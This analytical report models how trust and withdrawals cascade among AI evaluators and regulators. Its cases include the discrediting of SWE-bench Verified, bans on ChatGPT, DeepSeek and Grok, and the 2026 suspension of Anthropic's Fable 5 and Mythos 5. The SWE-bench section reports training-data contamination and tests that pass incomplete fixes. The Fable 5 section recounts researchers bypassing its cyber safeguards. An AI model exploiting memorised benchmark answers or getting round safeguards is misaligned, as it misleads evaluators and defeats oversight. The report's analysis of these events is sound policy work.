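The outcome also depends on what a contract does when two agencies disagree. If it uses the lower rating, one downgrade raises the interest rate to 90, which makes the other agency's good rating wrong and forces that agency to follow. If it uses the higher rating, a lone downgrade leaves the interest rate unchanged and makes the agency that issued it look inaccurate. Manso cites a sample of 50 loan contracts with triggers, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

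Manso suggests that agencies should collect a small fee from a company for as long as it survives, so that they prefer the milder of two equally accurate ratings. But fees can also make agencies too lenient, and critics blame them for the inflated ratings of mortgage securities before 2007. His argument assumes the fee is small compared with the value of the agency's reputation, which may not be true when a few large clients provide much of its income. An AI evaluator with only a handful of developers to rate would depend on them in the same way.

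### Where AI rules already depend on a certificate

Some rules on buying and selling AI work much like rating triggers. US federal agencies generally need a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme before they use a cloud service, including AI models that run in the cloud. Under the EU's AI Act, independent assessors issue certificates for some high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones, and can suspend or withdraw those certificates. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk had a similar effect on Pentagon contractors.

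Each of these works more like a switch and gives no graded opinion of how safely a model behaves. A change in one could therefore force many institutions into a directed withdrawal on the same day.

Losing a certificate could start a loop like Manso's. The developer in the earlier example has 100 customers, who each pay 1 and cost 0.4 to serve, and its monitoring costs 30. If 60 of those customers may use the system only while it has a certificate, losing the certificate leaves the developer with 40 customers and 24 to spend on monitoring. If it has no other money, it has to cut monitoring, the system becomes less safe, and the next evaluator would be right to fail it. A developer with large reserves could stop the loop by continuing to pay for monitoring.

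### How independent AI evaluators are

AI evaluators can agree without copying one another if they all use the same test. One such test is the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of the bug and writes a fix, which automated tests mark as right or wrong.

Developers report many of the published scores themselves. In February 2026, SWE-bench's maintainers ran the current models through their own leaderboard. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes this as notable because the results did not come from the labs.

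The research group Epoch AI also runs the benchmark independently. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group uses 484 of the 500 tasks, a prompt similar to one used for Anthropic's models, and editing tools in the style of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. These choices make its scores easy to compare with the developers' own. Matching scores are evidence that the developer reported its result honestly, but not that the tasks or the marking are sound.

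Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra evaluators. If ten evaluators are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average rating is only as accurate as that of about 1.8 independent evaluators. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for the main AI evaluators, but it is probably high among those who run the same tasks with the same automated marking.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

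OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having software engineers check an older benchmark and remove faulty tasks. On 23 February 2026, it became the first major developer to reject the benchmark, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

Its evidence came from two investigations. In the first, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Many automated tests rejected correct repairs, for example because a function did not have the exact name that the tests required, even though the task description did not include that name.

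Those faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score roughly 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

The second investigation looked for contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them used information from training about when a software project had introduced a particular feature.

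OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", but it was still maintaining its version on 6 March, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. We cannot tell from the label whether OpenAI persuaded Epoch AI or Epoch AI reached that conclusion on its own.

OpenAI based its withdrawal on new evidence, which it published in detail, rather than copying another evaluator. Its advice to switch to SWE-bench Pro was less well founded, because it had checked that benchmark for contamination and found less of it, but had not yet audited the quality of the tasks. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Anyone who had switched on OpenAI's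 word alone had moved from one badly flawed test to another. The 30% figure is not directly comparable with the one from the first audit, which covered only tasks that a model found hard, whereas the second also counted tests that were too lenient.

In the later audit, AI agents found 200 broken tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement. Human engineers reviewing the same suspicious tasks found 249, and were more than twice as likely to report tests that let incomplete repairs pass. If several evaluators used the same agents to check their work, they would probably overlook many of the same faults.

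So far the damage seems limited to the benchmark. Customers have no direct reason to abandon a model because a coding test has lost credibility, especially when the test's flaws affect every developer's scores. The loss of credibility matters more for oversight, because OpenAI uses measurements of coding ability to help decide what safety precautions a model needs.

### When users see others relying on AI and stop checking

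Trust in AI can also spread through copying. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who each faced 100 tasks. For each task they could work alone, accept an AI's answer, or use the answer and check it. They learned from experience how good the AI was, but got accurate information only when they checked. Accepting an answer unchecked gave them a vaguer and overly favourable impression.

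Biswas then added social proof, which made accepting answers unchecked more attractive to a person as more of their contacts did so. As its strength rose from zero to the highest level simulated, the share of tasks on which people checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%. Overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, even though the AI was no worse than before. This measure scores each unchecked answer as 0 if it was right, 0.5 if partly right and 1 if wrong, and averages over all tasks.

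Learning from other people's experiences did not have this effect. Without social proof, people's opinions of the AI moved closer together, but average overreliance stayed at 0.30 or 0.31 whether the network was random or had a few very well-connected members.

A simplified version of the model predicts a sudden jump. If *u* is the share of people who accept answers unchecked, *s* the strength of social proof, *c* the advantage of being careful and θ how strongly people respond to such advantages (here θ is not the strength of a system), then:

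*u* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ(*su* − *c*)))

With θ = 10, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3, the equation has stable solutions at about 7% and 93%, so a population could tip from one to the other. But at this strength of social proof, two stable solutions exist only if *c* is between about 0.26 and 0.34. The jump disappears in the full simulation, where people differ and the advantage of checking keeps changing. Checking declined smoothly, and populations ended up in the same place whether they started with high or low trust.

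Making checking easier helped little. With a weak AI, hard tasks and moderate social proof, people checked 4% of the time, and 12% when checking took a quarter of the effort. Everyone checked when people could see others checking and this influenced them strongly enough. Biswas chose the settings behind these figures rather than estimating them from data, so the direction of each effect is more informative than its size.

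A gradual loss of checking could still make an abrupt withdrawal possible, because institutions that stop testing a system have less private evidence about it. Suppose public evidence in the threshold model has a precision of 4. If the typical error in private evidence grows from 0.25 to more than about 0.63, some public news can leave both mass withdrawal and near-universal trust possible.

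## How withdrawals spread from one regulator to another

Some regulators ban a product at the first sign of trouble, and others wait until most of their counterparts have acted. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that the outcome can depend heavily on the exact mix. Each person in Granovetter's model has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person gains by acting too. These thresholds vary from person to person, whereas the threshold θ* in the global game applies to the whole system.

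Suppose each of 100 regulators will ban an AI system once a certain number of others have, and that this threshold is 0 for the first regulator, 1 for the second, and so on up to 99 for the last. The first bans the system without waiting for anyone. Its ban is enough for the second, their two bans are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 ban the system.

If one regulator's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first regulator still bans the system, but no other regulator will act after just one ban, so the process stops there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Someone who saw only the outcomes would think that the original group deeply distrusted the system and that the altered group had one eccentric member. An isolated ban is therefore weak evidence of how close the other regulators were to joining it.

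Real groups are probably less sensitive to small changes than this example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) returned to Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces this sensitivity. In the second group, one more ban for any reason would restart the process, because two regulators would ban the system once two others had. If each of the 99 regulators that held back had a 1% chance of banning the system for reasons of its own, there would be a 63% chance of at least one more ban.

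When Granovetter's threshold model is applied to regulators, they also respond only to bans that others have already imposed. A regulator that anticipated how others would act, as players in a global game do, might impose a ban early to prompt the others to follow.

### When the first to leave is large

A ban by the European Union would matter more to most developers than a ban by a small country. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) studies such differences by adding one large trader, like the financier George Soros, to a global game about attacks on a currency.

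To apply their result to AI, suppose one large institution holds a share λ of the total weight and the rest, all small, hold 1 − λ between them. The large institution's departure then counts as much as the departure of a fraction λ of all institutions. A regulator's weight would roughly be its market's share of the developer's income.

Suppose the large institution leaves in full view of the others. As in the basic model, an undecided small institution considers every share of departures among the other small ones equally likely. It therefore puts the chance of collapse at exactly *c*, the relative cost of leaving, when at least 1 − *c* of them would have to leave to bring the system down. Their combined weight is (1 − λ)(1 − *c*), and the large institution has already added λ:

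threshold after it leaves = λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *c*)

If the large institution openly stays, the small ones would have to bring the system down by themselves:

threshold after it stays = (1 − λ)(1 − *c*)

With λ = 0.3 and *c* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.79 after the large institution leaves and 0.49 after it stays, compared with 0.70 if there is no large institution. A system of strength 0.6 therefore survives if the institution stays and collapses if the institution leaves. A first mover with 3% of the weight makes hardly any difference, since the thresholds are then 0.71 and 0.68.

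These formulas include the large institution's weight but not what the others might learn from its decision. Corsetti and colleagues derive them for a first mover that knows much less than everyone else. If it knows much more, the small players disregard their own evidence and copy it. The table gives the thresholds for both cases, again with λ and *c* at 0.3. In the first row, everyone has accurate evidence, although one side's may still be much more accurate than the other's.

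| What the small institutions see | Large institution knows much less | Large institution knows much more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because all decide at once | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| It leaves | 0.79 | 1 |
| It stays | 0.49 | 0 |

In the bottom right corner, every system that could survive does survive, and just above it, every system that withdrawals could bring down collapses. The large institution's size no longer matters in these two cases, because the other institutions follow it for its knowledge. A respected safety institute with no purchasing power could have this kind of influence.

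The motives in the currency model fit AI less well. The large trader profits if the currency falls, so it attacks at any strength up to about 0.79, where its attack can bring the currency down. A large customer would rather the AI system survived. If its evidence were accurate, it would abandon the system only at strengths below about 0.49, where the system would fail even with its support. Corsetti and colleagues make a similar point about a pension fund with investments in the threatened country, whose presence should make attacks less likely. A regulator earns nothing from the system, so it has less reason than a customer to keep the system going.

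The model also predicts that small players will wait for the large one to move first, because they lose nothing by waiting and may learn something, while the large one can influence them by moving early. In the best-known national blocks of AI chatbots, however, smaller markets moved first, Italy against ChatGPT and DeepSeek and Indonesia against Grok, while the larger markets of the United States and the EU as a whole held back. Unlike the model's small players, a regulator does lose something by waiting, since residents remain exposed to the problem.

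### Italy blocks ChatGPT, and other countries investigate

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about the collection and did not check users' ages. It also cited a leak of ChatGPT users' data on 20 March. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then reopened the service on 28 April after adding an age check, publishing more information and giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training.

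Other authorities looked into the same problems but did not copy the order, and no other EU country blocked ChatGPT. Canada's and Spain's privacy regulators opened investigations in April. On 13 April the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, set up a task force on the service.

Other EU data protection authorities were free to issue their own bans. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so no single authority was in charge of its case, and all of them applied the same data protection law. The leak and the missing age check were public knowledge. If a visible ban were enough to set off others, this was a good opportunity for that to happen.

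The other authorities may have thought an emergency order was too harsh. They may also have had less need of one, because OpenAI offered some of its changes to users across Europe. As in the earlier bargaining example, a regulator gains little by joining in once the developer has made concessions, and here pressure from a single regulator may have been enough. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because OpenAI made its changes within a month.

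### DeepSeek: many bans, mostly for similar reasons

Two years later Italy was again the first to act, and this time other countries also imposed restrictions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had developed a model to rival ChatGPT at much lower cost. Its privacy policy stated that it kept users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China.

The Garante asked DeepSeek about its handling of personal data on 28 January. The company replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to EU data protection law. But the website still worked in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The reasons included DeepSeek's inadequate reply, a privacy policy available only in English, the storage of data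 in China and the lack of a representative in the EU. The order did not refer to any other authority's decision.

The table sets out the main steps that followed, drawing on a country-by-country list in Insurance Journal (2026), official documents and press reports.

| Date in 2025 | Institution | Measure | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Italy's data protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing data of people in Italy | DeepSeek's own reply and privacy policy |
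| Early February | Taiwan's government | Banned it in government departments | Security, including data reaching China |
| 4 February | Australia's federal government | Banned it on all federal systems and devices | Its own threat and risk analysis |
| After 4 February | Western Australia and Victoria | Banned it on state government devices | The federal decision |
| 6 February | South Korean ministries | Blocked it on government devices | How DeepSeek collected user data |
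| 15 February | South Korea's data protection authority | Had new downloads suspended | Its own assessment under privacy law |
| June | A German data protection authority | Asked Apple and Google to remove the app | Data safety |
| 9 July | Czech government | Banned it in public administration | A warning from its cyber security agency |

Journalists described the DeepSeek bans as a chain of countries. The News International's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans* puts Italy first and Taiwan next, with Australia "following suit days after". Information Age noted that Australia's announcement came after similar moves by Taiwan, Italy, Texas and parts of the US military. But the Australian official who signed the federal ban attributed it to a threat and risk analysis that had found an unacceptable level of risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the country's intelligence service had reached that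 conclusion.

South Korea's data protection authority also relied on its own investigation, which it announced on 7 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. It concluded that bringing the app into line with the law would take a long time. It then recommended a suspension, which DeepSeek accepted, according to another report in Fortune (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks, when DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and released a Korean version, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports. This is the only return in Insurance Journal's January 2026 list.

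The clearest copying took place within Australia. The WA Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) required state agencies to remove DeepSeek and report back by 19 February, and described the direction as aligned with the federal one. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* likewise begins with the federal finding of unacceptable risk. Neither document describes any tests by the state. The Australian Government had addressed its direction to federal bodies, so the states appear to have followed by choice. They had good reason to trust the federal government's judgment because it has its own intelligence service, much as small traders copy a large trader who is better informed. The state agencies then stopped using DeepSeek because their own governments told them to, just as US federal agencies stopped using Anthropic's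 products on their government's orders.

### What the Czech agency learned from ten earlier decisions

The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, was unusual in openly using other countries' bans as evidence. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) listed ten countries and territories that had acted by 4 April, counting several US states as one. Nine of them had followed Italy within about nine weeks. The agency reasoned that a shared culture or region could not explain action by such a mixed group, so its members must have identified a real risk. It also considered it "almost certain" that more countries would act in the coming months.

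Agreement among the ten counted for less than it seemed to, because they had not all investigated independently. Many had seen the same privacy policy and worried about the same Chinese laws, much as AI evaluators may share a test. The group was also less mixed than NÚKIB suggested, since seven of the ten were formal allies of the United States. India's finance ministry had asked its staff to avoid ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek, so its decision was weak evidence against DeepSeek in particular.

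But NÚKIB had plenty of other evidence. In its own analysis, it found that DeepSeek's Android app was poor at detecting whether someone had unlocked a phone's protected functions, which could help an attacker take over the device. Partner organisations confirmed that the iPhone app sent some data unencrypted. Security researchers had also found an open DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. The agency also cited classified and unclassified information from its partners, and Chinese laws that require companies to help the intelligence services.

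An information cascade is therefore an unlikely explanation. NÚKIB's own evidence supported the same conclusion as the earlier bans, and it might well have issued the warning without those bans. The list of countries may still have made the decision easier to defend. Prime Minister Petr Fiala said the government had acted on the agency's warning, according to KSAT's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025).

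None of these governments gave any sign of fearing that DeepSeek would collapse if others left, so the bans were not a run. Some were also only partial. The Czech warning and Victoria's guideline both exempt DeepSeek's openly available models if an organisation runs them on its own computers and meets certain conditions, so an agency could stop using the company's service but keep using its models.

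The bans did not spread everywhere. GZERO Media reported that by mid-February four US states (New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia) had banned DeepSeek on state-owned devices, but there was no federal ban. In Russia, President Vladimir Putin told the country's largest bank to work with Chinese researchers on AI.

### Grok: the same public evidence, different responses

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, saying that such images violated human rights and that Grok lacked effective safeguards. Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed in mid-January.

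Malaysia's communications regulator had sent notices to X in January, before Indonesia's decision. It said it was acting because X's replies to those notices relied mainly on users reporting abuse. Indonesia's decision came shortly before Malaysia's and may have brought it forward by a few days, but it cannot explain why Malaysia took up the matter.

Elsewhere, authorities investigated while Grok stayed online. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a case on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. X restricted the editing of images of real people in mid-January. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access before the end of January and Indonesia did so on 1 February, each after receiving assurances about safeguards.

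Few regulators needed to run their own tests, because Grok had posted many of the images publicly. In the threshold model, clear shared evidence like this can push nearly everyone to the same decision. Yet only two countries joined Indonesia in blocking the chatbot that month, while others with the same evidence investigated instead. Differences in law probably explain much of this, because some governments can block a service within a day, while others must first establish a breach and hear from the company.

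The blocks were also easy to reverse, so acting early was less risky. A regulator that expects to restore a service within weeks can use a block to bargain with the developer, which is quite different from withdrawing because the system is about to fail.

### How often regulators follow one another: evidence from medicines

Bans that spread get more attention than bans that nobody copies, so the famous cases make spreading look more common than it is. Medicine withdrawals provide a much larger sample. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched medical databases, reference books and regulators' websites for medicines withdrawn because of suspected harm. Nearly all the withdrawals took place between 1953 and 2013.

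| Where the medicine was withdrawn | Number of medicines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One country only | 179 | 39% |
| Two or more countries, but not worldwide | 240 | 52% |
| Worldwide | 43 | 9% |

After one country withdrew a medicine, at least one other usually followed, but worldwide withdrawal was rare. Near-universal action can happen quickly, as when aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days in March 2019, but the medicine withdrawals suggest that it is unusual.

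The evidence behind the withdrawals helps to explain why regulators disagreed. The best available evidence was reports about individual patients in 71% of cases, and it included randomised trials or systematic reviews in only 7%. Two careful regulators could easily draw different conclusions from a few case reports. Regulators were also slow to act. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for medicines launched after 1960.

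The study found that African countries withdrew significantly fewer medicines than countries on other continents. Onakpoya and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures that 39% of African countries lacked adequate regulatory capacity. This suggests that regulators with less capacity to investigate copy others less. A regulator needs staff to notice a foreign ban, find out whether the product is sold locally and remove it. AI regulators with few staff may likewise do nothing when another country acts.

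The figures probably understate how often regulators followed one another, because the study did not establish where each medicine was on sale. A medicine sold in only one country could not have been withdrawn anywhere else. Manufacturers also made some of the withdrawals themselves. AI chatbots are available in many countries, and governments learn of one another's bans within hours. AI bans should therefore spread faster than the medicine withdrawals did, though not necessarily to more countries.

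### How one country's decision can bind the rest of the EU

In the European Union, a ban on an AI system can spread from one country to others even if their regulators have not been persuaded that it is justified. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority that finds a breach gives the operator a short time to correct it. If the operator does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The notice must include the authority's evidence and the operator's arguments.

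The other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the measure concerns a practice that the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified, and all the national authorities must take suitable measures of their own without undue delay, according to the text published by the AI Act Service Desk.

An objection prevents this automatic extension. Under *Article 81* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission then consults the authority and the operator, and decides whether the measure is justified within six months of the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it approves the measure, every member state must act against the system. If it rejects the measure, the country that imposed it must lift it.

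If on 1 March an authority gives notice of a ban and nobody objects, the rest of the EU has to follow from the beginning of June. If somebody objects, the Commission must decide by the beginning of September. For a prohibited practice, the dates are 31 March and 30 April instead.

The rule gives a small country much more influence. Suppose its market accounts for 3% of the weight in the earlier model and the whole EU for 30%. With *c* = 0.3, a ban in that country alone moves the collapse threshold from 0.70 to 0.71, while an EU-wide ban raises it to 0.79. Customers elsewhere who hear about the notification may start looking for another supplier before the three months are over.

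A mistake could also spread if other authorities stay silent. Checking another country's evidence takes work, and an authority that doesn't object is unlikely to attract much blame, so one faulty investigation could remove a system from 27 countries. As a safeguard, the other authorities receive the reasons as well as the decision, which gives them more to check than the evaluators in the cascade example had. The Commission can also object, even if no national authority does.

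### What the procedure covers in December 2026

Articles 79 and 81 have applied since 2 August 2026, but there is little to enforce under them yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems. This law amended the AI Act but left both articles unchanged. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponed requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

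For now, the procedure matters mainly for prohibited practices and for rules already in force, such as those on transparency. A ban added on 2 December 2026 prohibits developers from offering AI systems in the EU that are intended to produce sexual images of children, or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. National authorities can enforce the ban through the 30-day version of the procedure.

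But they cannot use it against Grok. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the only enforcer of the Act for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as Grok, ChatGPT and DeepSeek's own chatbot. The same applies to AI built into the largest online platforms. Exceptions include AI in certain regulated products and in critical infrastructure. National authorities remain responsible for systems such as a recruitment tool that a software company builds on another developer's model, unless the tool is part of one of the largest platforms.

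A national authority that suspects a breach by a system the AI Office supervises can send the office a reasoned request to investigate. The office must reply within four months, saying whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. This makes a chain of national bans under the AI Act much less likely for the leading chatbots, but it concentrates the decision in the AI Office. If the office orders an EU-wide withdrawal, it acts as a large first mover in the model, and authorities and customers elsewhere will take note of the order.

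Countries can still act alone under other laws, because the AI Office's exclusive powers cover only the AI Act. Italy's Garante, for example, based its orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek on data protection law. Italy could therefore again be the first to block a chatbot, and the AI Act would not oblige any other country to follow.

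## What happens when a deployed system is pulled abruptly

A regulator can order an AI system's withdrawal with a single letter, but someone then has to shut the system off, find customers a replacement and settle the conditions for its return. The best-documented case is from June 2026, when Anthropic took two models offline within hours of a US government order and restored general access on 1 July. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, lost its California permits in October 2023 and never resumed its driverless service.

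### The steps of a recall

Customers of a hosted model send requests over the internet to computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. A recall begins when someone finds a fault and the developer or an authority decides that the model must be withdrawn. The developer warns customers if there is time, blocks their requests and may offer them another model. The developer then repairs the fault, persuades whoever objected that the repair works, and restores access, sometimes to a few customers first.

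Nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers.

| Step | Hosted model | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone finds a fault, or an authority objects | The same |
| Decision | The developer or an authority decides for everyone | Each operator decides for its own copy |
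| Notice | The developer can write to every account holder | Nobody has a full list of users |
| Shut-off | The developer stops answering requests | The developer can delete the download, but existing copies still work |
| Fallback | The developer can redirect requests to another model | Operators can switch models or carry on as before |
| Repair | One change reaches all users | Operators may ignore the new version |
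| Approval | An authority can test the repaired system | An authority can test the new version, but operators can alter it |
| Return | The developer can restore access in stages | The old version never went away |

A government can still order app stores, download sites and cloud companies to drop a public model, which would stop many casual users. Repairing the model is harder, because developers often put safeguards in separate programs that screen requests and answers, and someone running a downloaded model can leave those programs out.

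### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to defend their own systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

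Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The company did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an export-control directive, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m., so even customers who learned of the directive immediately had less than five hours to prepare.

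The directive covered only foreign nationals, but it applied to them wherever they lived. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic shut out everyone. If the order had allowed a few weeks to set up identity checks, most American customers might have kept access.

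Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. Probably few customers had come to depend on Fable 5 in four days, although they had adopted it quickly. On a service that passes companies' requests to many models, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

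Some customers may not have known they were using a suspended model, because some business software adopts the latest model automatically, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The firm advised companies to find every such connection and check that their contracts and internal rules allowed the replacement. Security teams had more to lose, because many were using Mythos to find flaws in their own software. More than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

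Replacing a system after years of use would be much harder. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how staff can lose the skills a system replaced, and how its mistakes can stay in an organisation's records. The paper's best-documented example is a system the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Turning the system off could prevent more such errors, but it did not help the families already accused.

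### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Anthropic had described the hacking skills of its Mythos models as too dangerous for public release, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards worried officials more than the same weakness in a less capable model would have. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the problem as minor and refused to fix it. Sacks also denied that the order was linked to the Pentagon's earlier designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

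Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. They had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access, but Anthropic later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

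Anthropic objected that Amazon's researchers had found only minor software flaws, which were already known and could be found by other public models without any bypass. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that outside testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a general way around the safeguards. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow bypass, so recalling a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. A spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in talks about the bypass and the export controls.

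Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the bypass was. In one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could do the same. One of them, Kimi K2.7, belongs to a family whose weights are public, so no US order could withdraw them. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government had overreacted.

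But officials also had to judge whether someone might find a worse bypass in a more capable model, and whether they could rely on Anthropic to respond. Tests of this one bypass cannot settle either question. They are also irrelevant to the suspected Chinese access, which would concern Mythos itself rather than Fable 5's safeguards.

The choice of export controls is harder to defend. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive relied on powers never designed for AI systems that the public can use over the internet. Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem, since the government said it was worried about a flaw that anyone could exploit, whatever their nationality.

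### Repair, approval and return

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Lutnick gave the first approval on 26 June, allowing Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", as reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

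The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the main concern is who uses a model, since officials can vet a hundred named organisations but not the general public.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

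The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The company also promised to let officials test its most capable models before release and to report serious bypasses to them quickly. Officials had reportedly insisted early in the dispute on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they settled for less, probably because no developer could have met that demand.

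Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have prevented the dispute, or at least made it more specific.

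Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon after. It was more restricted than before, and some users complained of blocked biology questions and weaker help with coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Subscribers also learned that they would soon have to pay extra to use it.

The order affected another developer too. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had approved.

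### Whether customers came back

Some customers moved to other developers in June. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. Between the week of Fable 5's release and the last full week of June, Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5% while total traffic grew by about 10%. The Chinese developer Z.ai gained the most, with its GLM models rising from almost nothing to 6.7% of traffic.

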